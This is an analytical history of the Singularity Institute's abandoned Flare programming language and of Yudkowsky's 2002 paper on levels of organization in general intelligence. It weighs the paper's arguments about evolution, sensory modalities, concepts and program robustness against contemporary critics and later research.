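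Yudkowsky had good answers to the last two points. He told Samantha Atkins that Flare's references could represent networks and loops, and that the interpreter would probably run the FlareCode tree directly, so the code would need translating only if a human wanted to look at it. He was less convincing about Lisp. He claimed he had never heard anyone suggest that it might be superior to Flare, although Atkins had recommended it to him in April. *Goals of Flare* admits to substantial experience of C++ "but none whatsoever in LISP".

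He made his main technical argument in June, in *Flare vs LISP* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He said that no other language had a standard way for one package to annotate another package's objects safely, and this was a real gap. He also claimed that Lisp could not easily distinguish a "sentence" in a prison from a "sentence" in a speech, but Common Lisp's packages already let two programmers use the same name for different things. If the gap was only a missing convention for annotations, a Lisp library could have supplied one without a new interpreter or editor.

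Erik Naggum came to much the same conclusion on the Lisp forum where Kaz Kylheku attacked Flare's use of XML. People were always inventing languages to add one or two features, he argued, because they didn't know they could have added them to Lisp. He advised Conley to learn Common Lisp first: "if Flare fizzles, you will at least not have wasted your time." Nobody from the Flare project replied in the thread.

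### What the team built, and why it stopped

The surviving record does not show whether anyone wrote the first line of code in August. The project's pages describe a design, including numbered levels of conformance for future interpreters, but no interpreter that met any of them. The SourceForge entry calls Flare "a powerful new programming language" without mentioning a release. Volunteers may have written part of an interpreter and never released it. According to Timelines, the institute obtained the domain flare.org on 21 December 2001, so it had probably not given up on Flare by then.

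Gwern Branwen, a writer who began following Yudkowsky's work around 2003, remembered finding the premise of Flare ludicrous and thought almost no effort had gone into it. Flare was cancelled at about the time Branwen began following the work, so Branwen's account is better evidence of the project's reputation than of what Myshkin's team did in 2001.

Part of Flare's premise was quite reasonable, since a well-funded team at Microsoft had built large software in a similar way. Microsoft's system, Intentional Programming, also stored programs as trees of structured data that programmers could view in different notations. *The Death of Computer Languages, The Birth of Intentional Programming* (Simonyi, 1995) reported that the developers had used the system for all further work on itself since 1 March 1995, and that by September its source tree had about 1.7 million nodes. Microsoft planned to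 turn the system into a product before 2000 but never released one. This suggests that even a working system and a large company, neither of which Flare had, were not enough to win over ordinary programmers.

Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, but work apparently stopped earlier. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article about the institute, says the project was "quietly shelved less than a year later", which would mean before late July 2002. The unsigned article attributes the decision to the institute's analysts, who concluded that inventing a language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". This is not the institute's own statement, and it is a little unfair to the 2001 plans, which never treated the language as a theory of intelligence. The institute's more obvious mistake was calling a language necessary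 when it already had a way to start without one.

Yudkowsky's April 2002 draft of LOGI fits the earlier date. In it, he wrote that good programming tools help with AI development but not with AI, though he still hoped a suitable language might make code less fragile. By 2005, according to the same Wikipedia article, the institute was tentatively planning to write its AI in C++ or Java.

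## Why did LOGI reject a single principle of intelligence?

LOGI was meant to supply a theory of how a mind works, which Flare did not. In a release notice, *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone had been waiting for science to "cough up a general theory of intelligence", and he called the paper the institute's "shot at the problem". He argued that intelligence has no single principle and that a mind needs many specialised parts that depend on one another. He thought AI had failed because researchers kept looking for one part that would be enough on its own.

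LOGI was to be a chapter in a collection that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing while they worked on their own AI system, Novamente. Pei Wang, another contributor, writes on his web page about the field that the collection had been under way since 2001. The draft appeared on the SL4 list on 7 April 2002, and Ben Houston, a reader there, was sending comments the next day. Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER*, announced it again on 21 April, when the book was still called *Real AI*. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalled that he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book under that name in 2007, with LOGI as its longest chapter, at 113 pages.

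In November 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he had given the paper "a number of months" because he had drawn on a great deal of science and owed something back. But he saw no duty to spend his life persuading academics of the theory, on "a battleground that's about to become obsolete". The abstract he published in 2007 is the 2002 abstract with "Part" changed to "Section".

### From the eye to the mind

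*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) starts from the fact that human intelligence evolved. Intelligence was useful to our ancestors because an animal that can predict the results of its actions can choose between those actions. But evolution cannot plan ahead, so a gene spreads only if it helps now, in bodies built by the genes that are already common. A new part that works only with an older one cannot spread until most of the population has the older one. Complicated organs therefore evolve piece by piece, with later pieces relying on earlier ones.

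He illustrated this with an eye in a simplified world where five genes each make one part: the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. Suppose each gene occurs independently in 20 per cent of the population. The chance that a child gets all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. A child who has the lens gene has only a 1 in 625 chance of having the other four, so the lens gene will almost never help and natural selection will favour it only weakly. Working eyes can become common only if nearly everybody already has most of the parts.

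It follows that humans share nearly all of their complex machinery. The differences between people, which we notice because we compete on them, are a "surface froth". Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should ignore whatever makes one person slightly cleverer than another and study what separates a human from an amoeba. He believed that the difference was a large set of interdependent subsystems, which he called a supersystem. He compared these subsystems to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and isn't specialised for hunting or any other task in the outside world. Without a heart, a person dies rather than just becoming less efficient.

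The eye calculation shows only that if the mind depends on many interlocking genes, nearly everyone must have them. For evidence that the mind is built that way, Yudkowsky relied on the brain itself, where anatomists divide the cortex into 52 areas per hemisphere according to how the cells are arranged. This map is suggestive, but two areas could look different under a microscope and still process information in much the same way.

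Yudkowsky took his account of evolution from Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists who opposed the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. Other researchers think the two went too far. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* defends a middle position, in which specialised mechanisms exist alongside general ones such as working memory and some kinds of learning. Yudkowsky could accept much of this, because his subsystems are specialised by their job inside the mind. Working memory can help with every kind of problem and still be an organ in his sense, just as the heart is an organ even though it serves the whole body.

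### Physics envy

Yudkowsky thought that most AI researchers of the previous fifty years had been looking for a single simple process that would explain intelligence. He called this "physics envy", because physicists have often found a few equations underlying many complicated phenomena. At various times, AI researchers had announced that the secret of the mind was deduction, induction or parallel processing. He pointed out that programmers already know the bottom layer of an AI, which is ones and zeroes, but don't know how to arrange them. Knowing the bottom layer helps them about as much as quantum electrodynamics helps somebody build a bicycle. He also criticized the promoters of early neural networks for advertising "the same parallel architecture as the human brain", when they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

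Yudkowsky noticed that the methods AI researchers reuse, such as search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms and semantic networks, all work on their own. A programmer can add a semantic network to a project without first building memory or vision. He called such methods generic rather than general, meaning that anyone can apply them to any problem but they usually solve only the easier cases. He was willing to use most of them to support an early AI, but not semantic networks, which he considered "poisonous to AI research".

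Yudkowsky also warned against treating "supersystem" as the next magic word. A mind needs the right subsystems doing the right things, he wrote, and complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless". His motto was "Necessary but not sufficient". This is sensible advice for a designer, but it makes the theory hard to test, because if a mind built from many parts failed, he could reply that they were the wrong parts.

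He expected programmers to simplify the human design to some extent, and wanted them to be nervous about it. For example, the psychologist Susan Carey had suggested, from the problems that tend to occur together in brain-damaged patients, that the circuitry for recognizing faces also helps people acquire any very fine visual expertise. A programmer who left out face recognition because it seemed peculiar to humans might lose a much more general ability.

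Yudkowsky's main example was the senses. Evolution may have used them for thinking partly because they were already there, so he didn't think it absurd that the first AI researchers tried to do without them. Their failure is one reason to think they were wrong, but he admitted that this argument proves far too much. It would also suggest that intelligence requires two legs, since nobody had succeeded with a non-bipedal intelligence either. He criticized the early researchers for never asking what the senses contribute to thought, and so never looking for a simpler replacement.

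### Why Eurisko had no successors

Yudkowsky also blamed physics envy for the disappearance of good ideas in AI. His example was Eurisko, Doug Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that Lenat's earlier program, AM, started from set theory and rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, and that Eurisko extended the approach to other fields and devised fleets that won a national tournament of the space-combat game Traveller two years in a row.

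Yudkowsky acknowledged that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but he thought that rules which improve themselves should have been useful in other people's programs, if only to tune a few settings. Hardly anyone used them, and as far as he could tell, even Lenat didn't in his next project, Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. This was bizarre to a programmer used to hoarding useful code. Yudkowsky inferred that researchers had treated Eurisko as a hypothesis about the one true essence of intelligence, and had moved on when the hypothesis failed.

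However, he also offered a more mundane explanation, which was that Lenat had not published the source code and nobody could quickly rebuild so complex a system. This may be enough by itself. The code's whereabouts remained unknown until after Lenat's death in 2023. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, in an encyclopedia entry on the program, add that somebody had to enter many new concepts and starting rules for each field in which Eurisko was to work. Lenat began Cyc to supply that general knowledge. On this account, he spent the rest of his career trying to provide what Eurisko lacked, rather than discarding it as a failed theory. A commenter in *lets reimplement eurisko* who searched for later work found almost none, apart from some improvements claimed by Ken Haase, but also found nobody arguing that the approach was a dead end. Researchers did neglect Eurisko, but this is weak evidence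 for physics envy.

### A crude but complete mind

Yudkowsky argued that a small institute could still have a chance of building a mind that needs all its parts, because programmers don't have to follow evolution's route. Evolution could improve each subsystem only for some immediate benefit, so our ancestors' brains were already very complex before they became generally intelligent. It reached the combination that produces general intelligence late and by accident. Programmers can aim for that combination from the start. They can add several parts at once, even if none is useful alone, and leave room for parts they plan to write later.

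He therefore expected a successful project to begin with primitive versions of all the subsystems, working together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". This was the seed AI of the institute's plans. Even a feeble general intelligence could help the programmers with the rest of the work, an advantage evolution lacked for most of its history. He warned that even this primitive mind would not be simple, because it would need a tremendous amount of machinery.

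This argument shows that programmers could build the parts in a different order, but not that crude parts would produce any general intelligence. The comparison with the heart suggests they might not, since a person whose heart pumped a tenth of the normal amount of blood would die. Yudkowsky wrote only that the right subsystems "may be able" to function together in a simplified state, and he had no working example. The only general intelligence anyone had studied appeared after its components had evolved for hundreds of millions of years. That might be because evolution can't plan, as he thought, or because the components have to be very good before the combination works.

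### The five levels

Yudkowsky called his theory of the mind's parts "deliberative general intelligence", or DGI. "Deliberation" was his term for the process we notice as an inner voice when we work on a problem. He thought it accounted for most of what intelligence accomplishes, and that it would be even more central in an AI than in a human. DGI divides a mind into five levels of organisation, with deliberation at the top, and each level uses the one below it.

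| Level | What it consists of | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures, which correspond to neurons in a human | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as sight, which turn raw input into layers of features | Genes specify most of it in humans; programmers would do so in an AI |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns, such as "red", that can recognise an image or change it | The mind learns them from experience and stores them |
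| Thoughts | Temporary arrangements of concepts, such as a sentence | The mind invents them as it needs them |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | It develops from patterns among the thoughts |

LOGI compared its levels of organization to those of the human body, which range from atoms and molecules through cells and tissues to organs. Knowing that the heart is an organ and haemoglobin is a protein doesn't tell anyone how to build a body, but someone who confuses organs with proteins will not make much progress. The higher levels also don't simply emerge from the lower ones. Evolution has shaped organs as well as cells, and similarly, a programmer who wrote excellent sensory modalities would still have to work out how concepts should form.

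Goertzel doubted that concepts always need the sensory level. In April 2002 he argued on the SL4 list that a mathematician can come up with a new concept by combining and reasoning from old ones, and only afterwards, "through great labor", find symbols and pictures for it. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician is still imagining abstract objects and how they behave. As evidence that imagery can be abstract, he cited an experiment in which rats were trained to press one lever after two flashes or two sounds, and another after four flashes or four sounds. When the rats got two flashes and two sounds together, they pressed the lever for four. They seemed to be keeping a single count of flashes and sounds that wasn't tied to either sense.

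The rats do show that a quantity can be separate from any one sense. But they derived it from flashes and sounds, and Goertzel was asking about ideas that come from other ideas. He also said that if "perception" covers abstract objects, he could not tell it apart from cognition. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the claim that every concept rests on perception means little if anything a mind can think about counts as a percept. Yudkowsky said he might add a paragraph to clarify the term.

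### Adding without knowing how

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the lower levels is a thought experiment about arithmetic. A computer stores 21 as the binary digits 10101 and 16 as 10000. It adds them one column at a time, from right to left, using a rule for what to write and what to carry. Only the leftmost column produces a carry, and the result is 100101, or 37. Each column holds two digits and perhaps a carry, so the rule needs to cover only eight cases, however long the numbers are.

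Researchers who didn't know that numbers are made of digits might treat "twenty-one" and "thirty-seven" as plain tokens, and try to build an adding machine by entering facts such as "twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven". To add any two 32-bit numbers, the machine would need a table of 2^64 entries, about eighteen billion billion, because each number has 2^32 possible values. A team that entered a billion facts every second would need nearly six centuries. Leaving out duplicates such as "sixteen and twenty-one" would only halve that time.

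Yudkowsky imagined how this field would explain its troubles. Philosophers would debate the "number grounding problem", volunteers would enter sums over the Internet, and hopeful futurists would say that earlier attempts at Artificial Addition had lacked computing power. He thought that real AI had a similar history. Its researchers complained that common sense seemed to require endless special cases. For example, if Anne overtakes Ben while both are walking directly from one town to another, she is then nearer to the second town. A symbolic program needs rules for this and countless similar facts, but a mind with a visual modality can picture the road and see the answer without a stored rule.

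Yudkowsky concluded from this that the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high-level process directly and leave out the levels that produce it. His extreme example was semantic networks, whose tokens have meaning only for the programmer. He quoted the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Yudkowsky used the same comparison against Goertzel's suggestion that a young AI could learn from the Web. He thought this would be like a blind and deaf person reading Chinese web pages, because the structure the AI could make out would be too simple to be useful and the rest would be too complex to learn.

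The second-worst mistake was to build in by hand what a mind ought to learn. Evolution gave us a visual cortex that detects edges, shading and motion, but no knowledge of butterflies. We form the concept of a butterfly from butterflies we have seen, and it stays connected to those memories and to related ideas such as fluttering. A programmer who wrote a butterfly-recogniser by hand would probably leave out most of these connections, even if they understood the five levels. The AI might also be unable to modify a concept it hadn't made. And it would miss whatever it would normally have learned while forming the concept, which might have helped it form the next one. Yudkowsky accepted that an early AI might need some handmade concepts, but wanted it to replace them as soon as possible.

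Yudkowsky admitted that the arithmetic analogy was "to some extent" unfair. Even if the imaginary researchers fail for the reason he gives, real AI researchers may have failed for a different one. The analogy was also unfair to the adding machine, because a Martian who read through a table of sums could spot the regularities and realise that the program was about addition, whereas a semantic network contains nothing comparable to find. The second concession just makes semantic networks look worse, but the first is important because the thought experiment shows only that leaving out a level can produce these symptoms. Showing that this happened in real AI would have required putting the level back and seeing whether the symptoms went away.

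He also didn't mention that the imaginary researchers need only binary digits and a rule with eight cases, not a supersystem. That is the sort of short, unifying answer that someone with physics envy hopes for. The analogy is a good argument for lower levels, but it undermines the case against simplicity.

When Yudkowsky retold the story in *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he mentioned levels of organisation as one possible moral and then drew different ones. In this version the researchers fail because they lack "a basic insight" and do almost anything to avoid looking for it. His example of such an insight was Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities, which had replaced dozens of clumsy logics with one compact piece of mathematics. He also mocks someone who wants to develop a general arithmetician by evolution, as nature did. That is consistent with LOGI, where he called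 evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". His praise for a compact insight fits LOGI less well. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) objected that the analogy treats intelligence as something simple, like arithmetic, when it may just be our name for a bundle of abilities, a description Yudkowsky would have accepted in 2002.

### Would a designed mind have to be complex?

The evolutionary argument gives a reason why the human mind has many parts, but a designed mind might need fewer. Evolution can't discard a design and start again, so some of the brain's complexity may be there only for historical reasons. Yudkowsky knew this, and his warnings against tidying up that complexity assume that most of it is useful. Evolution is a harder problem for his position because it shows that at least one simple process can lead to general intelligence. It consists of little more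 than copying, variation and selection, with no built-in information about eyes or minds, yet it produced both.

A week after the draft appeared, Goertzel argued on the mailing list that evolution, along with some neural networks and search methods, has a kind of general intelligence, and that its problem is that "it uses too many resources". In *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) traced the disagreement to their different definitions of a pattern. For Goertzel, a pattern in something is a simpler representation of it, and simplicity depends on the size of the smallest program that can produce it. For Yudkowsky, a pattern is a useful approximation that takes less computing to produce. A program that plays chess by checking every possible continuation does well by Goertzel's measure because it can be very short, but terribly by Yudkowsky's because it would take far too long to choose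 even its first move.

Yudkowsky's example was the match between Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. He treated them as about equally strong, though Kasparov considered 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue two billion. The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect his point. Deep Blue's method is far simpler, but something in Kasparov's brain makes each move he considers worth vastly more. Yudkowsky reserved the word "general" for whatever does this across a wide range of problems, and called a method merely "generic" if it could solve them all with unlimited computing power.

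This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. He now argued only that a simple process needs a lot of computing power to produce intelligence, not that it can't do so. How much that matters to a programmer depends on how much computing power is available, and nobody could rerun evolution on the cluster the institute planned to use. But the reply also confuses the process that makes a mind with the mind itself. Kasparov's brain is complex, and no programmer wrote it. Instead of rerunning evolution or writing every subsystem by hand, a programmer could write a fairly simple learning procedure and let it produce the complexity. LOGI relies on learning for concepts, and the evolutionary argument gives no reason why learning couldn't also supply much of what lies beneath them.

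Other contributors to the 2007 book put more weight on general methods. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills that let a system learn anything, and described a prototype meant to acquire specific knowledge for itself. Marcus Hutter went much further and proposed a single principle of intelligence, a mathematical recipe called AIXI. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, explain that AIXI would achieve intelligence by any standard that amounts to maximising some quantity, but may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. A more modest version tests every program up to a chosen length and runs the best one. There are about 10^30 programs just 100 bits long, and a mind would presumably need many more bits, so no computer at the time could put Hutter's principle to use.

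The editors took this result to mean that, if one accepts such a standard, creating general intelligence is basically a matter of using time and memory efficiently. They described LOGI as starting from "a maverick cognitive science theory" and said it was still at the conceptual design stage. They leaned towards Yudkowsky's view on the need for specialised parts. They guessed that any AI with resources as limited as ours would also have specialised abilities, but considered it an open question whether a machine could be so good at the purely general part of intelligence that it didn't need them.

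## Which parts of the LOGI mind were programmers to build by hand?

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write the two lowest levels of the mind, the code and the sensory modalities, and to let the AI learn or invent the rest. The sensory level also included parts that aren't senses, such as a system for forming memories. He thought programmers could safely write this level because the senses are the closest thing the brain has to fixed machinery. They process information in definite stages, and some of their neurons have clearly defined functions.

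He also thought good programmers were likely to write too much code, because their usual job is to work out how a person would solve a problem and turn that method into a program. Someone who gives a young AI a puzzle will be tempted to program the solution. He considered "knowing what not to program" the most important skill for an AI developer.

### Slow neurons and fast chips

The slowness of neurons, which had already led Yudkowsky to cut his hardware estimate, also meant that programmers couldn't simply copy the brain's methods. Because neurons fire about 200 times a second, a brain can take at most 200 sequential steps a second, but its 10^14 or so synapses, the connections between neurons, can all work at once. A good PC in 2002 took about two billion sequential steps a second. Yudkowsky remarked that if chips were as slow as neurons, a PC would need 10^14 of them to do anything interesting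 in real time.

Distance is also less of a problem for a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, or 75 centimetres in the time between two firings, so in principle a signal can cross the whole brain in about one step. Light travels only 15 centimetres between two steps of a 2 GHz chip. A message therefore takes at least dozens of steps to cross a room-sized cluster of computers, and a programmer can't have every part of the system constantly communicating with every other part.

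Houston, who was studying neuroscience when he read the draft, disputed several of these figures. He wrote that some neurons fire up to 1,000 times a second, and that crossing the brain probably takes at least five steps because signals pass through chains of neurons. Neither correction changes much, since the chip still performs two million steps in the time the fastest neuron takes to fire once. His more serious objection was that chemical processes inside each cell probably represent as much information as the firing does, in which case counting only synapses and firings leaves out half of what the computer must replace. But the processes he described take seconds or minutes, which is longer than it takes to recognise a face.

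Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with memory. Seeing a dog on a beach may remind someone of an old holiday. The brain might find such memories by comparing the current scene with every stored memory at once. It could do this because the neurons that store a memory can presumably also do the comparing, whereas a computer has to bring each memory to the processor. He had no particular evidence that the brain works this way, but it was a plausible example of a task that suits neurons better than a cluster.

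One solution is to program the same enormous comparison as efficiently as possible and wait for faster computers. Houston's comments make this look more practical than LOGI does. He had seen pharmacology researchers run massively parallel calculations on special-purpose machines that cost less than a million dollars. He explained that such shortcuts become available once an algorithm is settled, but very little would be settled in an experimental AI project.

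The bolder solution is to ask how memory would have evolved on a computer. Yudkowsky suggested "fuzzy hashing". A hash function calculates a number from a piece of data, and the program uses that number to choose a compartment for storing it. To find the data again, the program repeats the calculation and looks in that compartment. Ordinary hash functions scatter similar items, so a photograph with one altered pixel would probably end up somewhere unrelated. A fuzzy hash would put memories that are mostly alike in the same compartment. If a million memories were spread evenly over a thousand compartments, the AI would need about a thousand comparisons to search the right one, instead of a million. Calculating the hash might take a million steps, one after another, which would be far too slow for neurons but would take a 2 GHz chip less than a thousandth of a second.

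But this would make the AI miss some associations. If the dog on the beach went into a compartment full of beaches, it might not remind the AI of a dog in a park. Yudkowsky accepted that such a mind could often overlook things obvious to people, and hoped it could compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

Yudkowsky didn't explain how to calculate the hash, which is most of the problem. Computer scientists already had methods like this for data whose similarity a formula can measure, but nobody had a formula for the similarity of two memories. A week after the draft appeared, he told Goertzel that he couldn't think of a good way to define similarity that would be useful for intelligence. Without a definition, a programmer can't decide which memories belong in the same compartment.

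### Why small changes break programs

Flipping one random bit in a running program will often crash it, while a similar disturbance in a neural network usually makes the output only slightly worse. Yudkowsky called human code "crystalline" because it consists of long chains of steps that depend on one another, so a single failure can stop everything. Neurons carry the same information along many noisy channels.

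He traced this difference to how brains and programs come into existence. Every improvement in evolution starts as a copying error or a new combination of genes. A design that stopped working after each small change could never have accumulated many improvements, so the designs that exist today tolerate small changes. Programs don't develop this way. A programmer who had been thinking slightly differently would probably have written a program that worked about as well, but nobody writes a program by making random changes to an earlier one and keeping those that help.

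Yudkowsky described evolved systems as having smooth "fitness landscapes". A fitness landscape is an imaginary map on which similar designs are close together and height shows how well each design works. On a smooth landscape, a small step changes the height only a little, so trial and error can lead to better designs. Goertzel complained that a real landscape with peaks at every scale is fractal, not smooth. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant that improvements lie a short distance apart, and asked for a better word.

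Yudkowsky dreamed of a programming language in which ordinary code would tolerate errors, but he thought this was probably far too much to ask. In any language, a programmer works from a goal down to one exact set of instructions, and the chip carries out exactly those. A better language might solve part of the problem. Flare, as its designers described it, would have helped mainly by catching mistakes. Its invariants would have stopped a faulty program with an error, which is useful to a programmer, but an error-tolerant program would carry on with a slightly worse answer. Yudkowsky expected the programmers of an early AI to build error tolerance into the design deliberately. At the higher levels it could come from learning, because a concept that the AI had formed from messy experience should cope with messy new cases.

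Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky acknowledged that artificial neural networks are also easier to train than human-written code. People design these networks and run them on ordinary chips. The networks tolerate small changes because each result is the sum of many small contributions, few of which matter much. A programmer who wanted a smooth foundation for a mind could therefore have built it from such networks, but LOGI gives them only a supporting role.

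### Feature detectors and feature controllers

The human eye contains about 100 million rods and 5 million cones, the cells that respond to light, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to compress the signal. Its early layers compare the brightness of each spot with that of its surroundings, which picks out where the light changes. Later layers contain cells that respond to edges, or to movement in a particular direction. The primary visual cortex then starts to extract orientation, colour and depth, and passes its results to areas that recognise objects and areas that track where they are.

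Yudkowsky called each of these processes a feature detector. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, so no single step has to detect a face directly from raw light. Sight could therefore have evolved piece by piece, starting from a light-sensitive patch of skin.

A feature detector registers a vertical edge that comes into view, while a feature controller puts one into the mental image when a person imagines it. LOGI needs both because the mind uses a concept to recognise things and also to change how it imagines them. Yudkowsky expected the same circuits to do both jobs, working upwards for seeing and downwards for imagining.

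He presented controllers as a hypothesis. Neuroscientists knew that a great many connections run from the visual cortex back to the relay station between it and the eye. Controllers would explain those connections, but he wrote that his theory required controllers and neuroscience only allowed for them. He also wrote that the connections had no standard explanation. Houston answered that quite a few papers had linked them to the control of image contrast. The connections could serve both functions, but if they help control contrast, their existence is weaker evidence for controllers.

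Experiments on mental imagery offered better support. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had found in brain scans that imagining something activates the primary visual cortex. Yudkowsky also cited an illusion in which people who look alternately at green horizontal bars and red vertical bars afterwards see a reddish tint between black horizontal bars and a greenish tint between black vertical ones. The psychologists Finke and Schmidt had produced these tints using mental imagery. Few volunteers would know about the illusion, so they were unlikely to be faking it, even unconsciously. In May, Yudkowsky told Goertzel it was an established fact that imagining a cat produces a cat-shaped pattern of activity in the visual cortex.

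These findings suggest that imagination uses the visual system, but not that it works by running detectors in reverse. Reversing a detector is difficult because detectors discard information. Many different scenes have a vertical edge in the same place, so a controller that produces the edge must select one that fits the rest of the image. LOGI describes what a good result would look like but gives no procedure for producing one.

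### Billiards, Go and program code

Yudkowsky advised against giving a young AI human vision because it is very complicated and scientists didn't understand it well enough to copy. A team that followed the accepted theory might leave out feature controllers, since the theory didn't include them.

Human vision also saves computing power in a way that would be hard to program. The eye sees fine detail only in the centre of its field of view. A visual cortex with maximum resolution everywhere would need 10,000 times as many cells. But because resolution varies, an object's image in the brain changes size and shape as the object moves away from the centre, and every later stage has to allow for the distortion. Evolution can adjust all the stages together, but a programmer has to keep track of them. "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" therefore recommended giving the AI a smaller,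 less efficient sense with the same resolution everywhere. It also mentioned the practical objection that later code might come to depend on this simplification, as software written before 2000 depended on two-digit years.

He proposed three senses that a primitive AI might start with, in order of difficulty:

- a sense for billiard balls that move according to Newton's laws;
- a sense for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, far larger than the usual 19 by 19;
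- a sense for program code, the "codic cortex" of his earlier plans.

Each sense would belong to a small virtual world inside the computer. Earlier AI researchers had also used such "microworlds". Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, had a world of blocks and tables, and it received every relevant fact about them as a logical statement. Yudkowsky instead wanted the AI to find the important features itself. He also wanted the worlds to include uncertainty, objects made of parts, and events that continued while the AI was still thinking.

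Yudkowsky did allow one large shortcut, in which the AI would receive accurate data directly from its microworld, such as the positions of the balls. Much of the work of human vision goes into reconstructing objects from the light that reaches our eyes. He thought that if programmers degraded the data and then wrote a routine to restore it, the second step would only undo the first.

He nevertheless called this a dangerous step, because it departs so far from biology and removes a source of complexity that might matter. He admitted that an AI that had to learn to reconstruct its world might develop something interesting in the process. The shortcut makes sense if programmers write the senses by hand, but the argument for it doesn't apply to senses the AI learns. The approach also depended on his theory being right about what senses contribute to thought. He thought the same was true of copying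 human vision, which would help only by accident if the programmers didn't know what vision was for.

Goertzel still thought that a young AI could learn from the Internet, because much of it wasn't meant for human readers. Programs did most financial trading and most analysis of biological data. An AI could begin with numbers in financial and biological databases, and move on to the news reports and gene descriptions that accompany them. Yudkowsky argued that markets and genes have different regularities, so they don't form a single world and each needs its own specialised machinery.

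If he was right, programmers would have to write a new sense for each new kind of environment, at least until the AI could write its own. People seem to need fewer senses. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Kasparov had no special sense for chess, but had an ordinary visual cortex and had formed extremely powerful concepts about the positions he saw with it. People also use their eyes to understand things that aren't visible, for example by drawing a graph of market prices.

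### Why the eye has three kinds of cone

After choosing a world, a programmer still has to decide which features the sense should detect. Yudkowsky found a principle for this in psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour.

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on two things. At each wavelength λ,

L(λ) = E(λ) × R(λ)

where E is the light falling on the surface, R is the fraction that the surface reflects, and L is what arrives at the eye. A reddish object in bluish light can therefore send the eye the same light as a bluish object in reddish light. Yet a lemon looks yellow both in the sun and in the shade. This ability to see a stable colour despite changes in the light is called colour constancy.

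Human eyes have three kinds of cone, each sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. Describing how a natural surface reflects light takes five to seven numbers, and the cones supply only three, so some surfaces that reflect light differently look the same. The mismatch is smaller than LOGI suggests, because three or four numbers give an excellent fit once one allows for which wavelengths human eyes are sensitive to.

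Shepard (1990), in *Possible evolutionary basis for trichromacy*, looked for the explanation in daylight instead, which varies in essentially three ways. It gets brighter or dimmer. It is yellower in direct sun and bluer in the shade, where most of the light comes from the sky. It also gets redder or greener, depending on the height of the sun and the amount of water vapour in the air. A visual system with three channels can measure all three changes and correct for them.

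The evidence about daylight came from Judd, MacAdam and Wyszecki (1964), who analysed 622 samples. Yudkowsky also credited them with the measurements, but they had combined sets of 99, 249 and 274 samples from other researchers. They found that they could reconstruct typical daylight by adding two adjustments to an average spectrum, in amounts that depended on the conditions. The third way daylight varies is in overall brightness.

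Shepard wrote that natural selection "may have favored" three channels for this reason. Yudkowsky was more certain, calling three the exact number required. Later experiments count against that. In *Robust colour constancy in red-green dichromats*, Álvaro, Linhares and colleagues (2017) showed natural scenes in simulated daylight to four people with normal colour vision and seven with only two working kinds of cone. Both groups had robust colour constancy. *Color constancy for daylight illumination changes in anomalous trichromats and dichromats* tested a larger group with a real scene under real lamps, and again found that constancy held in daylight.

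Having three color channels also limits people's ability to tell surfaces apart less than LOGI implies. According to *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*, light in natural surroundings varies with direction, which lets people distinguish most pairs of surfaces that would look identical under a single light.

Yudkowsky's broader lesson, which doesn't depend on the number three, was that a sense should detect what stays the same when the signal changes, rather than every regularity in the signal. When people tilt their heads, the image on each retina changes almost everywhere, but the room still appears stationary. This lesson has held up better. In the experiment with real lamps, people with normal vision were slower to notice the light becoming bluer or yellower, as daylight does, than redder or greener. *Chromatic Illumination Discrimination Ability Reveals that Human Colour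 Constancy Is Optimised* likewise found that constancy works best for bluish daylight.

He used the same principle to separate senses from concepts. The mind would use a sense to recognize that a tilted chess pawn is still the same pawn, and a concept to recognize that two different butterflies are both butterflies.

### Two programs for the same numbers

In the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program can calculate the numbers recursively, by calling itself to get the two earlier ones, or iteratively, by starting at the beginning and adding its way up. Yudkowsky asked what features an AI would have to detect to see these as the same piece of code, in two slightly different "orientations". LOGI doesn't print the programs, but in Python they might be:

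```
def fib_recursive(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib_recursive(n - 1) + fib_recursive(n - 2)

def fib_iterative(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Both programs return 55 for n = 10 but share almost no text. Changing the first line inside the second program to `a, b = 0, 0` barely alters its text but makes it always return 0. Yudkowsky made this point to Goertzel with a program that had one machine instruction zeroed. How similar two programs look is therefore a poor guide to whether they do the same thing.

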